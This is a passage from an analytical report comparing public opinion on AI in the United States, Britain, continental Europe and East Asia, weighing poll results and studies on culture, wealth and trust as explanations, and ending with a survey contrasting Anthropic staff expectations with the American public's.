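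The polling company Mandate found a similar gap in 2026, when it surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven countries on the continent. According to an article in Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. When asked about AI's merits, 41% of Germans, 43% of Poles, 44% of the French and 45% of Italians and Hungarians gave a neutral answer or didn't know.

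The article concludes that Europeans have not made up their minds. This may be slightly overstated, because people with a settled but mixed opinion can also give a neutral answer, like "equally" in the Pew survey.

### Harm, nervousness and benefits

The gap disappears on one question in the 2026 Ipsos survey, where 38% of Americans and 37% of Germans agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 38% of Britons agreed too. The French had been level with the Americans on this question a year earlier. But in the 2026 survey, 62% of Britons were nervous about AI, compared with 41% of Germans.

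These results are compatible because the share who agree about benefits doesn't show how many of the others disagree and how many are undecided. In YouGov's nine-country poll, which reported both sides, 25% of Americans expected more benefits and 36% more drawbacks, compared with 35% and 24% of Germans. The French were almost evenly split, at 31% and 27%. At the time, Ipsos also found that the share convinced of AI's benefits was seven points higher in Germany than in the United States. The two countries drew level only because the German share fell sharply in the spring of 2026, a drop no other survey has yet confirmed.

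France is the hardest country to classify. The British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion, followed by France, then Britain, then Germany. In most polls that ask about harm or worry, Americans are more negative than Germans, but it is less certain that Britons are more negative than the French.

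### Differences within Europe

A YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues (2026) covers the widest range of European countries. It draws on polls of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, and most of the polls took place in September and December 2025. The table gives net scores for 11 of the countries on AI's effect on society (first column) and its future effect on economic growth (second column).

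| | Society | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | −23 | −10 |
| **United States** | −23 | −6 |
| **France** | −13 | −14 |
| **Australia** | −10 | −2 |
| **Germany** | −5 | +5 |
| **Canada** | −2 | +7 |
| **Poland** | +1 | +10 |
| **Netherlands** | +2 | +10 |
| **Italy** | +3 | +5 |
| **Romania** | +17 | +12 |
| **Spain** | +20 | +18 |

Spain and France are 33 points apart on AI and society, while France and the United States are only ten apart. The French are also more pessimistic than Americans about AI and the economy. Canada is slightly more positive than Germany, which counts against the idea that English-speaking countries share one attitude, although Canadians were among the most negative in the Public First poll. Britain and the United States fit the pattern much more consistently than the other English-speaking countries.

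Other surveys also find the French unusually gloomy about AI. *ChatGPT is widely known across Europe*, from CEDMO, a Central European research network that studies digital media, reports that 62% of French respondents described AI as ominous and 60% worried about its future use. In Estonia, 62% described it as exciting.

People who like AI don't necessarily want technology to move faster. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), a survey of ten European countries, 46% of people in Spain thought technological change was too fast. This was the highest share of the ten, although Spaniards are the most favourable to AI in the YouGov polls. In Germany, 42% thought it was too slow. Across the ten countries, 46% of people with only basic schooling found the pace too fast, compared with 26% of those with advanced degrees.

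Men were more positive than women in all nine of Mandate's countries. English and colleagues found the largest gap in the Netherlands, where 42% of men but 22% of women expected AI to help the economy. The article in Social Europe suggests that women may be more negative because they are the main victims of deepfakes and harassment that uses AI. This is a reasonable guess, but to confirm it, a poll would have to ask women for their reasons. It also seems to explain women's views of AI's effect on society better than their views of its effect on economic growth, and in the Netherlands the gap between men and women is wider on growth.

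Age matters most for AI use. In Spain, 70% of people aged 18 to 24 use AI at least weekly in their personal lives, but only 23% of those aged 65 and over do. In YouGov's nine-country poll, 23–38% of continental Europeans under 30 were worried about their future careers, compared with 40–49% of those in English-speaking countries. Still, the European Commission has found similar fears among younger workers in Europe, according to *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026).

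The European Commission's regular survey, the Eurobarometer, is of limited help here. It covers members of the European Union, so it can't compare them with Americans or, since Brexit, with Britons. Its questions can also be very broad. In one question about digital skills, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) tells respondents to think of household appliances they control remotely and phone apps that organize their day, so someone who uses a smart thermostat but has no interest in chatbots could answer it confidently.

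Party differences on the continent don't follow the American pattern. English and colleagues found that supporters of the German Greens were less likely than other Germans to avoid AI altogether. Supporters of the right-wing parties Vox in Spain and Brothers of Italy, and people who had voted for Marine Le Pen in France, were more likely to avoid it than other voters in their countries. Age may explain some of this, since Green supporters tend to be young. People can also avoid AI without disliking it. But Mandate found that positive and neutral answers outnumbered negative ones among progressive voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain.

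### American opinion in 2026

Americans were consistently negative about AI in 2026 polls, although the figures vary with the answer options. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys based on probability samples. The table combines figures from that paper with figures from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026). The middle column shows people who gave equal weight to both sides, an option missing from the Quinnipiac figures.

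| | Negative (%) | Equal (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February: effect on society over 20 years (Pew)** | 40 | 31 | 16 |
| **March: more harm or more good (Quinnipiac)** | 55 | – | 34 |
| **May: more harm or more good (Gallup)** | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| **June: more concerned or more excited (Pew)** | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Quinnipiac found almost four times as many positive answers as Gallup to a very similar question, presumably because half of Gallup's respondents chose the middle option. Many Americans, then, have mixed feelings and choose a side only when a pollster makes them.

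Opinion became more negative during this period, but how much depends on the starting point. In Gallup's polls, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%, about the same as in 2023 (40%). In Pew's, the share who are mainly concerned rose by just two points between the summers of 2025 and 2026. The trend is clearer from 2021, when 37% were mainly concerned and 18% mainly excited, according to TechSpot's *Young Americans growing increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

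The larger change was among young adults. The share of Americans under 30 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In Pew's June survey, 55% of this age group were more concerned than excited. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) describes the same shift in the Public First poll. In 2025, the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who expected AI to improve society was four points higher than the share who expected it to make society worse. A year later it was 13 points lower, and young Britons had changed in much the same way.

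Meanwhile, the share of American adults who said they used chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026, according to Pew. People can find AI useful themselves and still dislike what they think it is doing to the country. Americans were more positive about their own use than about AI in general. Of all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it.

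Much of the anger in 2026 was about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In a June poll, Ipsos found that 44% of Americans opposed building new ones in the United States. In May, only 27% agreed that data centres would bring significant growth and jobs to their community. The most common concerns were the strain on water supplies (50%) and energy (41%). Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, but 59% of Republicans were concerned.

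### Testing the explanations

Social Europe's article first proposes data centres as a cause. Mandate found that 63% of Americans would consider a data centre next door bad news, compared with roughly 20–30% in the European countries. This gap is much wider than the one on whether AI harms society. It is good evidence that Americans and Europeans feel differently about data centres, but weaker evidence that data centres made Americans dislike AI, because people who already dislike AI will probably object to living near one. Americans were also already much more likely than Germans to expect AI to mostly harm their country in the 2021 World Risk Poll, before ChatGPT and the building boom that followed it. Data centres may have made American opinion worse, but they can't have created the difference.

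The article also argues that Europe has not yet had a wave of job losses attributed to AI. Perceptions are consistent with this. Britain and Spain are 66 points apart on AI's effect on job security, and 33–36% of people in the English-speaking countries are worried about AI's impact on their future careers, compared with 21–28% on the continent. But few people seem to be basing their views on their own situation. Only 6% of American workers told Ipsos in June 2026 that AI would replace their job, and Britons are less likely than the average worker in the 32-country Ipsos survey to expect to be replaced (22% against 35%). The countries differ in their beliefs about the labour market in general, which people could get from real layoffs or from reading about them. Nobody has shown that opinion of AI is more negative where it has eliminated more jobs.

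If the belief comes from reading, heavier media coverage might be the cause, but for now this is a guess. In June, 79% of Americans told Ipsos that they were seeing more coverage of AI than six months before, and the share who thought it mostly favourable fell from 44% to 38% in a year. To explain the gap with Europe, however, British and American coverage would have to be heavier or more hostile than German or Spanish coverage, and none of these polls measures that. Knowledge of AI doesn't clearly separate the countries either, since 65% of people in Britain and 66% in France say they know a great deal or a fair amount about it.

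Distrust of technology companies is a better-supported explanation, at least within Britain and the United States. Only 37% of Britons trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data, ten points below the average in the Ipsos survey. In the United States, 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Among Americans under 30, the age group whose opinion of AI has fallen most, that trust dropped from 30% to 20% in a year. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* attributes American pessimism to a wider distrust, including a belief that the economy is "rigged" for the rich and powerful. But the Ipsos report on the 2026 survey finds little correlation between believing that the economy is rigged and expecting AI to improve it. Many people who think the system is broken seem to see technology as a way around it. Distrust may still have a different effect in the United States,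 but the international figures don't support it as a general explanation. The Melbourne study also found Germans and the French less willing to trust AI than Americans and Britons, although it asked about AI systems rather than the companies that make them.

Party politics explains some of the differences among Americans but little of the gap with Europe. Up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain see AI as harmful, according to Mandate. If progressives made up half of the American public and 57% of them held this view, 43% of everyone else would also have to hold it for the national figure to reach 50%. That 43% is still eight points above the continental average. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI. A year earlier, it had found that no more than 39% of people in Germany, France or Spain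 were mainly concerned, so even the Republican figure is higher than that of any of these countries.

American party differences are also recent. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%, but these changes offset each other and the national total was still 59%. Confidence in the government changed in a similar way after Donald Trump returned to office. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%.

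The last proposed cause is that people who rarely use chatbots have less reason to like them. Mandate's figures fit this well, with 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans using a chatbot weekly, compared with 65% of Spaniards. The YouGov figures fit it only for Britain. English and colleagues found that 23% of Britons use AI weekly in their personal lives, but that 37% of Americans do, more than in Italy (35%) or France (about a quarter), where opinion of AI's effect on society is less negative.

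Other evidence is against it too. American opinion soured as use grew, and it soured most among the young, who use AI more than their elders. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in Gallup's 2026 international survey, people in rich countries with many daily users tended to be *more* afraid of what AI will do, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Wealth alone can't explain why Americans and Britons are more negative than continental Europeans, though, because Germany and Denmark are rich too.

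English and colleagues raise a different possibility, that continental opinion is a few years behind. English-speaking countries have often gone through social and commercial changes some years before their neighbours, so continental Europeans may become pessimistic later. If so, the large undecided groups in Germany, France and Italy should gradually turn against AI. The recent fall in German belief in AI's benefits could be the start of this. But Germans also became less nervous about AI over the same year, and Americans were already more pessimistic than Germans in 2021, when hardly anyone in either country had used a chatbot like today's.

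## Does culture explain the differences?

People often attribute national differences in opinion about AI to culture, but they could find a cultural explanation for almost any result. A writer can cite a Confucian respect for learning to explain Chinese enthusiasm for AI, but could have cited a Confucian respect for order to explain wariness if the polls had found that instead. To test such an explanation, researchers have to measure people's values separately from their opinion of AI, then check whether the two are correlated. The few studies that have done this suggest that culture affects what kind of AI people want more clearly than whether they want it.

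### Control and connection

The most direct test of culture's role is *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Stanford University and Kogakuin University in Tokyo. It starts from a distinction psychologists draw between two views of the self. People with an independent view see themselves as separate individuals who act on their own goals and feelings, and see their surroundings as a background to act on. People with an interdependent view see themselves as connected to other people and to their surroundings, and adjust to what the situation demands. If an office is too noisy, someone with an independent view is more likely to try to change it, while someone with an interdependent view is more likely to get used to it.

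Earlier research had found that the independent view was more common among European Americans, the interdependent view was more common in China, and African Americans combined the two. Ge and colleagues reasoned that AI is part of a person's surroundings, so European Americans should want AI that stays under their control, and Chinese people should be more comfortable with AI that influences them.

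They first ran a pilot study to check the premise, with 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese participants. Each participant was shown seven pictures of a person and an environment joined by two arrows of different sizes, and chose the one that showed which should ideally influence the other more. A score of 1 meant that the environment should strongly influence the person, and 7 meant the reverse. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The Chinese participants differed reliably from both American groups, but all three averages were near the middle of the scale, and group membership accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the answers.

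The main study had new participants: 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese. Each read about one of six imagined future systems, such as an AI that runs a home, looks after people's health or monitors endangered animals. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how important it is for people to control what the AI does and how important it is for people to feel connected to it. They also picked one description of their ideal AI from each of nine pairs, for example one with feelings or one without. The table gives the two ratings and four of the nine choices.

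| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importance of controlling AI (1–5)** | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| **Importance of feeling connected to AI (1–5)** | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| **Prefer AI with feelings and emotions (%)** | 24 | 44 | 82 |
| **Prefer AI with autonomy (%)** | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| **Prefer AI that also needs care from people (%)** | 17 | 31 | 59 |
| **Prefer AI that sets the terms of the interaction (%)** | 20 | 20 | 52 |

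Group membership accounted for 5% of the variation in how important people considered control, 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices combined. So the groups differed least over control, which Chinese respondents also considered important. A habit of giving high ratings can't explain these results, because Chinese respondents rated connection higher than European Americans did, but control lower.

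The samples were small and not well matched. In the main study, the Chinese participants were on average about nine years younger than the European Americans, and 70% of the Chinese participants were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. About a third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The differences remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included the people who had failed the attention checks. But they acknowledge that they didn't measure other possible causes, such as a need to belong or a fear of losing one's job to AI.

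A more serious problem is that only the pilot measured people's view of the self, and a different set of people answered the questions about AI. The two studies show that Chinese and European American participants differ in both respects, but not that the Chinese participants with the most interdependent view of the self are the ones who want a connection with AI. The results would look the same if the wish for connection came from using apps with friendly, talkative assistants, and those apps happened to be more common in China.

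The researchers did test a related idea, that the importance people attach to control and connection accounts for the differences in their nine choices. They estimate that it accounts for a little under half of the difference between the Chinese participants and the European Americans. But the importance ratings and the choices are all opinions about AI, so this analysis can't show that those opinions come from a deeper view of the self.

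The African American results are the best evidence that culture explains some of the differences, because African Americans and European Americans have the same national government and largely the same AI products. African Americans rated connection half a point higher than European Americans did, more than 40% of the gap between European Americans and the Chinese. On the nine choices, their average was about a quarter of the way from the European American average to the Chinese average. Some differences of this kind can therefore arise without any difference in government or censorship, although the two American groups also differ in ways other than their view of the self.

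We can't infer from these findings who approves of AI. Someone who wants an obedient tool may well be happier with the software on their phone than someone who wants a warm, autonomous companion. Ge and colleagues suggest that the American emphasis on control may contribute to public distrust of AI companies, but they didn't ask anyone about them.

### Ethical priorities in four countries

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a second direct comparison, studied how 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia weigh 11 ethical principles common in AI guidelines. Each participant imagined that an AI system was diagnosing an illness, assessing a loan application or teaching a course. They then chose 11 times between two systems, each with four ethical features, such as a design that protects privacy. Forced choices have an advantage over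 ratings because participants can't call everything important.

Participants overall gave the most weight to privacy, followed by fairness and transparency. Solidarity was the least popular principle. Chinese participants gave much less weight than the others to privacy and to avoiding harm. If two systems were identical except that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, the estimates imply that Australians would choose privacy about 60% of the time, Germans 56% and Chinese participants 52%.

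This could mean that people in China care less about privacy, or that more respondents there answered at random, since careless answers reduce the weight of every principle. The Chinese weights were below average for nine of the 11 principles, as we would expect if carelessness were part of the cause. The order of the principles is safer evidence. Fairness and transparency came ahead of privacy and every other principle in China, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of this order.

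Carroll and colleagues also sorted the participants into four groups by their choices. The largest group, 47% of the sample, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility, and Chinese participants were the most likely to belong to it. The researchers suggest that these people trust institutions to oversee AI and see no need to think about the details. People who simply rushed through the questionnaire would also have ended up in this group.

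The other countries don't fit a division between East and West very well. Germans didn't differ significantly from the overall average on any principle. Australians gave unusually high weight to avoiding harm, while Americans gave it less than average. On this point Americans were closer to the Chinese than to the Australians, which few theories of culture would predict.

People's general attitude to AI also had no significant effect on which of the four groups they belonged to. If people who like AI and people who dislike it have much the same ethical priorities, those priorities are unlikely to explain why AI is more popular in China.

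### Robots in fiction and religion

According to a popular version of the cultural argument, Americans grew up with stories about murderous robots and the Japanese with stories about friendly ones. Ge and colleagues begin their paper with *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which a robot, played by a real android, reads poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster. They contrast *Sayonara* with American films such as *The Terminator* and *Her*, and report that American audiences were astonished to see machines more sensitive than the people.

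The religious version of the argument is that Christianity separates human beings sharply from everything else, while in Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, spirits can live in trees, rocks and tools. Ge and colleagues quote Kohei Ogawa's remark that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object". On this view, a machine that seems to think alarms people in the United States but isn't very strange to people in Japan.

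Some evidence suggests that people in the two regions think differently about robots. One study that Ge and colleagues cite found that Germans and Americans had a more human-centred view of a humanoid robot's mind than Koreans and Japanese did. But Germans are much less nervous about AI than Americans are, so a shared view of robots doesn't lead to the same opinion of AI.

Another problem with fiction as an explanation is that Hollywood films are popular nearly everywhere. Spaniards could see *The Terminator* too, yet in YouGov's polls they are as positive about AI's effect on society as Americans are negative. The film came out in 1984, so it can't explain why American concern about AI has grown markedly since 2021, although it may give people an image for a worry that has some other cause. Public attitudes can also influence films, since studios make the films they think audiences will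 find believable.

To test the argument about fiction with a survey, researchers would have to ask people which stories they know, and the large international surveys of opinion on AI don't include that question. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers showed randomly chosen people in several countries a film with either a kind robot or a cruel one, then asked them about AI a month later. The delay matters because a film with a cruel robot will make almost anyone a little nervous about robots right after watching it.

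### South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

The Japanese are neither very excited nor very nervous about AI, and Ipsos (2025) calls Japan "a bit of an outlier". They are less excited than people in several countries with no Shinto tradition, including Italy and Poland. If gentle robots and a belief in spirits in objects made people welcome AI, Japan should be among the most enthusiastic countries in the world.

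South Koreans are much more excited about AI than the Japanese in the Ipsos surveys, and less worried. In the 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in any of the 25 countries, including Japan. Yet South Korea has a far larger Christian minority than Japan. If Christianity made people wary of thinking machines, we would expect South Koreans to be more worried than the Japanese.

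Psychologists usually consider the interdependent view of the self common in Japan, South Korea and China. Because the three countries share this view, it can't explain why their publics differ so much in their enthusiasm for AI. It might explain why all three are less worried than Americans, which is the strongest part of the regional argument. But Germans and Poles are also much less nervous than Americans, so lower worry about AI isn't unique to East Asia.

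The result for Japan also depends on the question. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in Japan were slightly more hopeful about AI than people in China. Like the Germans at that time, they may have expected more from AI in the long run than from the products they already knew.

Taiwan is a useful comparison for China because the two share a language and many traditions, but Taiwan is a democracy with a free press. *Opinions on Technology* (Rieger, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured attitudes to technology and to state control of it in Germany and East Asia. *How culture and gender shape our view on technology*, an article from the German business school WHU, reports significantly lower acceptance of technology in Germany than in China, Vietnam, Japan or Taiwan. It also argues that censorship is not the explanation, because people in Taiwan perceive the risks of technology much as people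 in China do.

This is a good argument that censorship is not the only possible cause of a relaxed attitude to risk. It is a weaker argument that censorship has no effect in China, because two societies can hold the same opinion for different reasons. Taiwan makes many of the world's most advanced computer chips, for example, so its people may like technology for economic reasons that have little to do with tradition. The comparison also concerns technology in general, and Rieger and colleagues published it before ChatGPT existed.

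Japan doesn't rank above Germany in every survey. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions compared people's expectations of new technologies in 25 countries. In a chart of the results in Kaiser's *Global Technology Climate*, Japan is near the bottom, next to Germany. South Korea is in the lower half, and Taiwan is close to the United States. The chart shows no common East Asian attitude toward new technologies.

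### Values and approval in 24 countries

The World Values Survey allows a broader test because the same people answer hundreds of questions about religion, family, politics and science, as well as one about AI. Flanders and Nungsari's analysis, mentioned earlier, used provisional data from interviews that began in 2024 or 2025. Among those who gave an opinion, 57% said that AI is good for humanity, but more than one in ten of all respondents said they had never heard of AI.

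The data cover the three regions very unevenly. The sample includes the United States, but its only countries in continental Europe are Sweden, Greece, Slovakia and tiny Andorra. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and Britain are all missing. In East Asia, the sample includes Japan and Taiwan but not South Korea or mainland China. The analysis can therefore show how values relate to opinions of AI in general, but it can't directly explain the gap between China and the United States.

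Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict people's opinion of AI from their other answers. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model's predictions correctly identify which is which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful answer was whether science and technology make the world better or worse. No other answer was useful in nearly as many countries.

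That result is less informative than it may seem. Without the science question, the model is still correct about 75% of the time, because people's other answers contain much of the same information. We would also expect people who like technology in general to tend to like a particular technology. Flanders and Nungsari reply that AI raises concerns of its own, such as surveillance and machines that make decisions, so a person could love science and dislike AI. This is true, but the finding does not explain why some people are optimistic about science.

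The study also sorted respondents into 11 profiles based on their broader values, without using the question about AI. One profile consists of secular people with liberal views on private life and little confidence in institutions, and another of religious people with traditional views on the family. The share who think AI is good for humanity ranges only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles. If broad values determined opinions of AI, some profiles should be overwhelmingly in favour and others overwhelmingly against.

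Knowing a person's profile barely helps predict their opinion of AI. Someone who guessed "good" for every respondent would be right about 57% of the time. Using the profiles would change the guess for only one of the 11, the religious traditionalists, of whom 49.1% say "good", and would improve overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The profiles account for 0.7% of the variation in opinion, according to the more technical measure that Flanders and Nungsari use.

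Religion doesn't neatly separate supporters of AI from critics either. The least favourable profile is religious, but in three other profiles with strong religious or traditional values, between 60% and 61% think AI is good. The most favourable profile is secular, but so is one of the less favourable ones, at 54%. These profiles can't test the claim about Shinto, because they measure how religious people are rather than whether they believe objects have spirits.

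The same value may have opposite effects on different people. Among people with a moderately secular and liberal profile, those further from religious and family authority were more favourable to AI. Among active members of clubs and associations who trust institutions, those further from such authority seemed less favourable. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that a secular person may see AI as an escape from inherited authority, or as a way of handing decisions to something nobody can hold to account.

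This second relationship was too weak to be certain, and the exact profiles depend on technical choices. When the researchers sorted people in three other ways, the only difference between profiles that appeared every time was that optimism about science matters more in some than in others. The finding that the profiles have a small overall effect is much more secure. When the researchers gave every country the same number of respondents, the share of variation explained by the profiles rose only to about 1%.

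Group membership explains 33% of the variation in Ge and colleagues' study, while values explain less than 1% here, partly because the studies asked different questions. People may disagree about whether an ideal AI should have feelings and still agree that AI is good for humanity. The studies also grouped people differently. Ge and colleagues compared groups from China and the United States, so the 33% includes the effects of everything that differs between the two countries, from apps to newspapers, and is an upper limit on the effect of culture in that sample. The profiles here group people from many countries by what they believe.

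### Wealth, hope and trust

Income is the main alternative to culture as an explanation. Kaiser describes NIM's survey of more than 25,000 people, conducted between December 2024 and March 2025 in nearly all the large economies except China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Asked which new technologies were most important, people most often named AI. They then rated how new technologies would affect their own lives and their country over the next five years. The richer the country, the less optimistic its people were, even after adjusting for age and education. NIM's *What Drives Optimism (or Fear) About Technology?* describes an earlier survey of 7,000 people in seven countries, in which Brazilians and South Africans were also more optimistic than people in the richer countries.

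China would fit this pattern, because its income per head is far below that of the United States or Germany. If people in poorer countries generally expect more from technology, Chinese optimism needs no cultural explanation. People in a country with bad roads and crowded hospitals may see more for technology to improve.

There are exceptions. Singapore is one of the richest countries and also one of the most optimistic in Kaiser's chart. Americans are richer than Britons but more optimistic about technology, and Britain comes last of the 25 countries. Some of the pattern may also come from the samples, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss people with little money or education, who NIM found are less optimistic about technology.

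In the World Values Survey, approval of AI doesn't fall steadily as income rises. Flanders and Nungsari also sorted the countries into three groups by their people's values. In a mostly poorer group that includes Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru, 57% of those with an opinion think AI is good for humanity. In a mostly richer group that includes the United States, Japan, Sweden and Taiwan, 61% do. The share is highest, at 66%, in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, but the people there who had heard of AI and had an opinion were a more select part of the population.

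People in rich countries also hear more about AI. Pew Research Center found a strong correlation between national income and awareness of AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. News about job losses and deepfakes may be making the better-informed publics more cautious. But awareness can't fully explain the differences, since Germans and Americans have heard about the same amount and differ a great deal in how nervous they are.

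Hope for the economy is closely related to income. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where the most people think it will benefit the economy. People may be excited because they expect to become richer. But the same respondents answered both questions within a few minutes, and someone who likes AI will probably also say it helps the economy. The correlation would be better evidence that hope leads to excitement if the hope came first, for example if a country's optimism about its economy in 2021 predicted how its people reacted to ChatGPT.

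A third alternative explanation is trust in government. Excitement about AI tends to be high where people trust their government to regulate it responsibly, and Ipsos thinks the low trust in the United States (31%) could explain much of the nervousness there. Ipsos also found that the pattern was not mostly due to differences in the age of countries' populations. Stanford HAI reports that South-East Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it.

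The explanation is plausible, but trust doesn't always have the same effect. People who trust the health service may welcome AI in hospitals because they expect doctors to supervise it, while people who have had to bribe officials may welcome AI because they wouldn't have to bribe a computer. Flanders and Nungsari call the first mechanism stewardship and the second substitution, and mention a study of online content moderation in which people who distrusted other humans were more inclined to trust AI. In their own model, after accounting for other answers, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could even be associated with a *less* favourable view of AI. The data can't show which mechanism was at work, because nobody asked people whether they wanted AI to assist or replace officials.

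### Why 30 countries are too few

Each of these explanations rests largely on correlations across 20 to 30 countries, which are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Suppose trust in government and excitement about AI had a correlation of 0.5 in 30 countries chosen at random from a much larger number, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17, which is very weak, to 0.73, which is strong. Even if one explanation had a correlation of 0.4 and another 0.6, we couldn't say which mattered more.

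Countries also aren't independent cases. Indonesia and Malaysia have closely related languages, a common majority religion and many of the same trading partners. If both are enthusiastic about AI, they provide less evidence than two unrelated countries would. The 30 countries may therefore provide only as much statistical evidence as 15 or 20 independent ones.

The possible causes also tend to occur together. Much of South-East Asia has lower incomes than western Europe, faster growth, more trust in regulators and stronger family ties, and any of these could explain its enthusiasm for AI. Statisticians can adjust for income only if there are enough rich countries with the other features and enough poor countries without them. Singapore is rich and has the other features, but one small country is not enough evidence. Any difference that remains after researchers adjust for everything they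 have measured is unexplained, and calling it "culture" doesn't show that culture caused it.

A pattern across countries can even be the reverse of the pattern among individuals. In Kaiser's results, richer people are more optimistic about technology, but richer countries are less so. A rich Brazilian is likely to be more hopeful than a poor one, yet Brazilians are on average more hopeful than the Swiss. The World Values Survey shows a similar reversal for optimism about science, which is the best predictor of a person's opinion of AI. Of the three groups of countries, the one made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco has the lowest optimism about science but the highest approval of AI. A researcher with only national averages might conclude that optimism about science makes people dislike AI.

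China, the country that most needs explaining, is also often missing from the data sets that researchers use to explain national differences. It wasn't in the published Ipsos results for 2025, the Pew survey, the NIM survey or the 24 samples from the World Values Survey. Anyone who applies correlations from these data sets to China assumes that they hold there too. That assumption looks doubtful after a test by Flanders and Nungsari, who repeatedly trained their model on 23 countries and used it to predict opinions in the 24th. The model was right about 65% of the time on average, but in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it did little better than guessing, or worse.

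Nervousness about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023. A society's basic values usually change slowly, so culture can't have caused such a sudden rise, although it could influence how strongly different societies react to the same event.

### What a better test would look like

A better study would begin by filling the gap in Ge and colleagues' design, asking the same people in China, the United States and several European countries about their view of the self, religion, income, trust in institutions and opinion of AI. If culture explains the difference between two countries, that difference should shrink when researchers compare people with similar values. Suppose 80% of Chinese respondents and 40% of Americans approve of AI, but the figures are 65% and 50% among people with an equally interdependent view of the self. That view would then account for up to 25 of the 40 points. If the difference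 remained at 40 points, the researchers would have to look for another explanation.

Comparisons within a country would help separate culture from government. Ge and colleagues note that some regions of China are more independent in outlook than others, though all have the same national leaders and censors. If people in the more independent regions wanted more control over AI, culture would be a likely cause, provided the regions were about equally rich. To test the effect of government instead, researchers could compare places with a common language but different political histories, such as Taiwan and China, or eastern and western Germany.

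Another test would be to survey the children of immigrants. The children of Chinese immigrants in Germany, for example, grow up with German laws, schools and news, but may learn some of their values from their parents. If their opinions of AI were closer to those in China than to those of other Germans of the same age and education, the values they learned at home would probably be part of the reason. Families who emigrate aren't typical of the country they leave, so the comparison would work best with immigrants from several countries.

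Experiments could test trust and economic hope more directly. Flanders and Nungsari propose describing an AI system with the same abilities to everyone, while randomly varying who runs it, who owns it, who benefits from it and whether a person checks its decisions. An American might read about a diagnostic program owned by a large technology company, or about the same program in a public hospital that passes the savings on to its patients. If American approval rose nearly to the Chinese level in the second case, distrust of companies would be a better explanation than a cultural fear of machines. If approval hardly changed, the cultural explanation would become more plausible.

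Studies like these are still rare. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, the review mentioned earlier, covers 251 works on public attitudes to AI, and only about one in ten compares several countries. Nearly 60% rely on ordinary surveys, and about 12% use experiments within a survey. More than a quarter of the works are about the United States, and 8% are about China.

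## What do elites in the three regions expect of AI?

The officials, scientists and company leaders who fund, build and regulate AI may have quite different expectations of it than the public does. In the United States, researchers have surveyed AI experts and company staff directly. For China and Europe, they mostly have to rely on official documents, speeches and interviews. Part of the apparent difference between American and Chinese elites may come from the kind of evidence, because someone drafting a five-year plan for the Communist Party has reasons for caution that a software engineer answering a survey doesn't have.

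### American company staff and experts

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now but differed on what it will do next. Of the staff who responded, 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). More than half of the staff also think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expect that of their own jobs.

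Anthropic's staff already seem to save more time with AI than Americans who use it at work do. Among the staff, 59% say that it cuts the time they need for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the Americans. But people who expect fast progress are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and the staff stand to gain if progress is fast.

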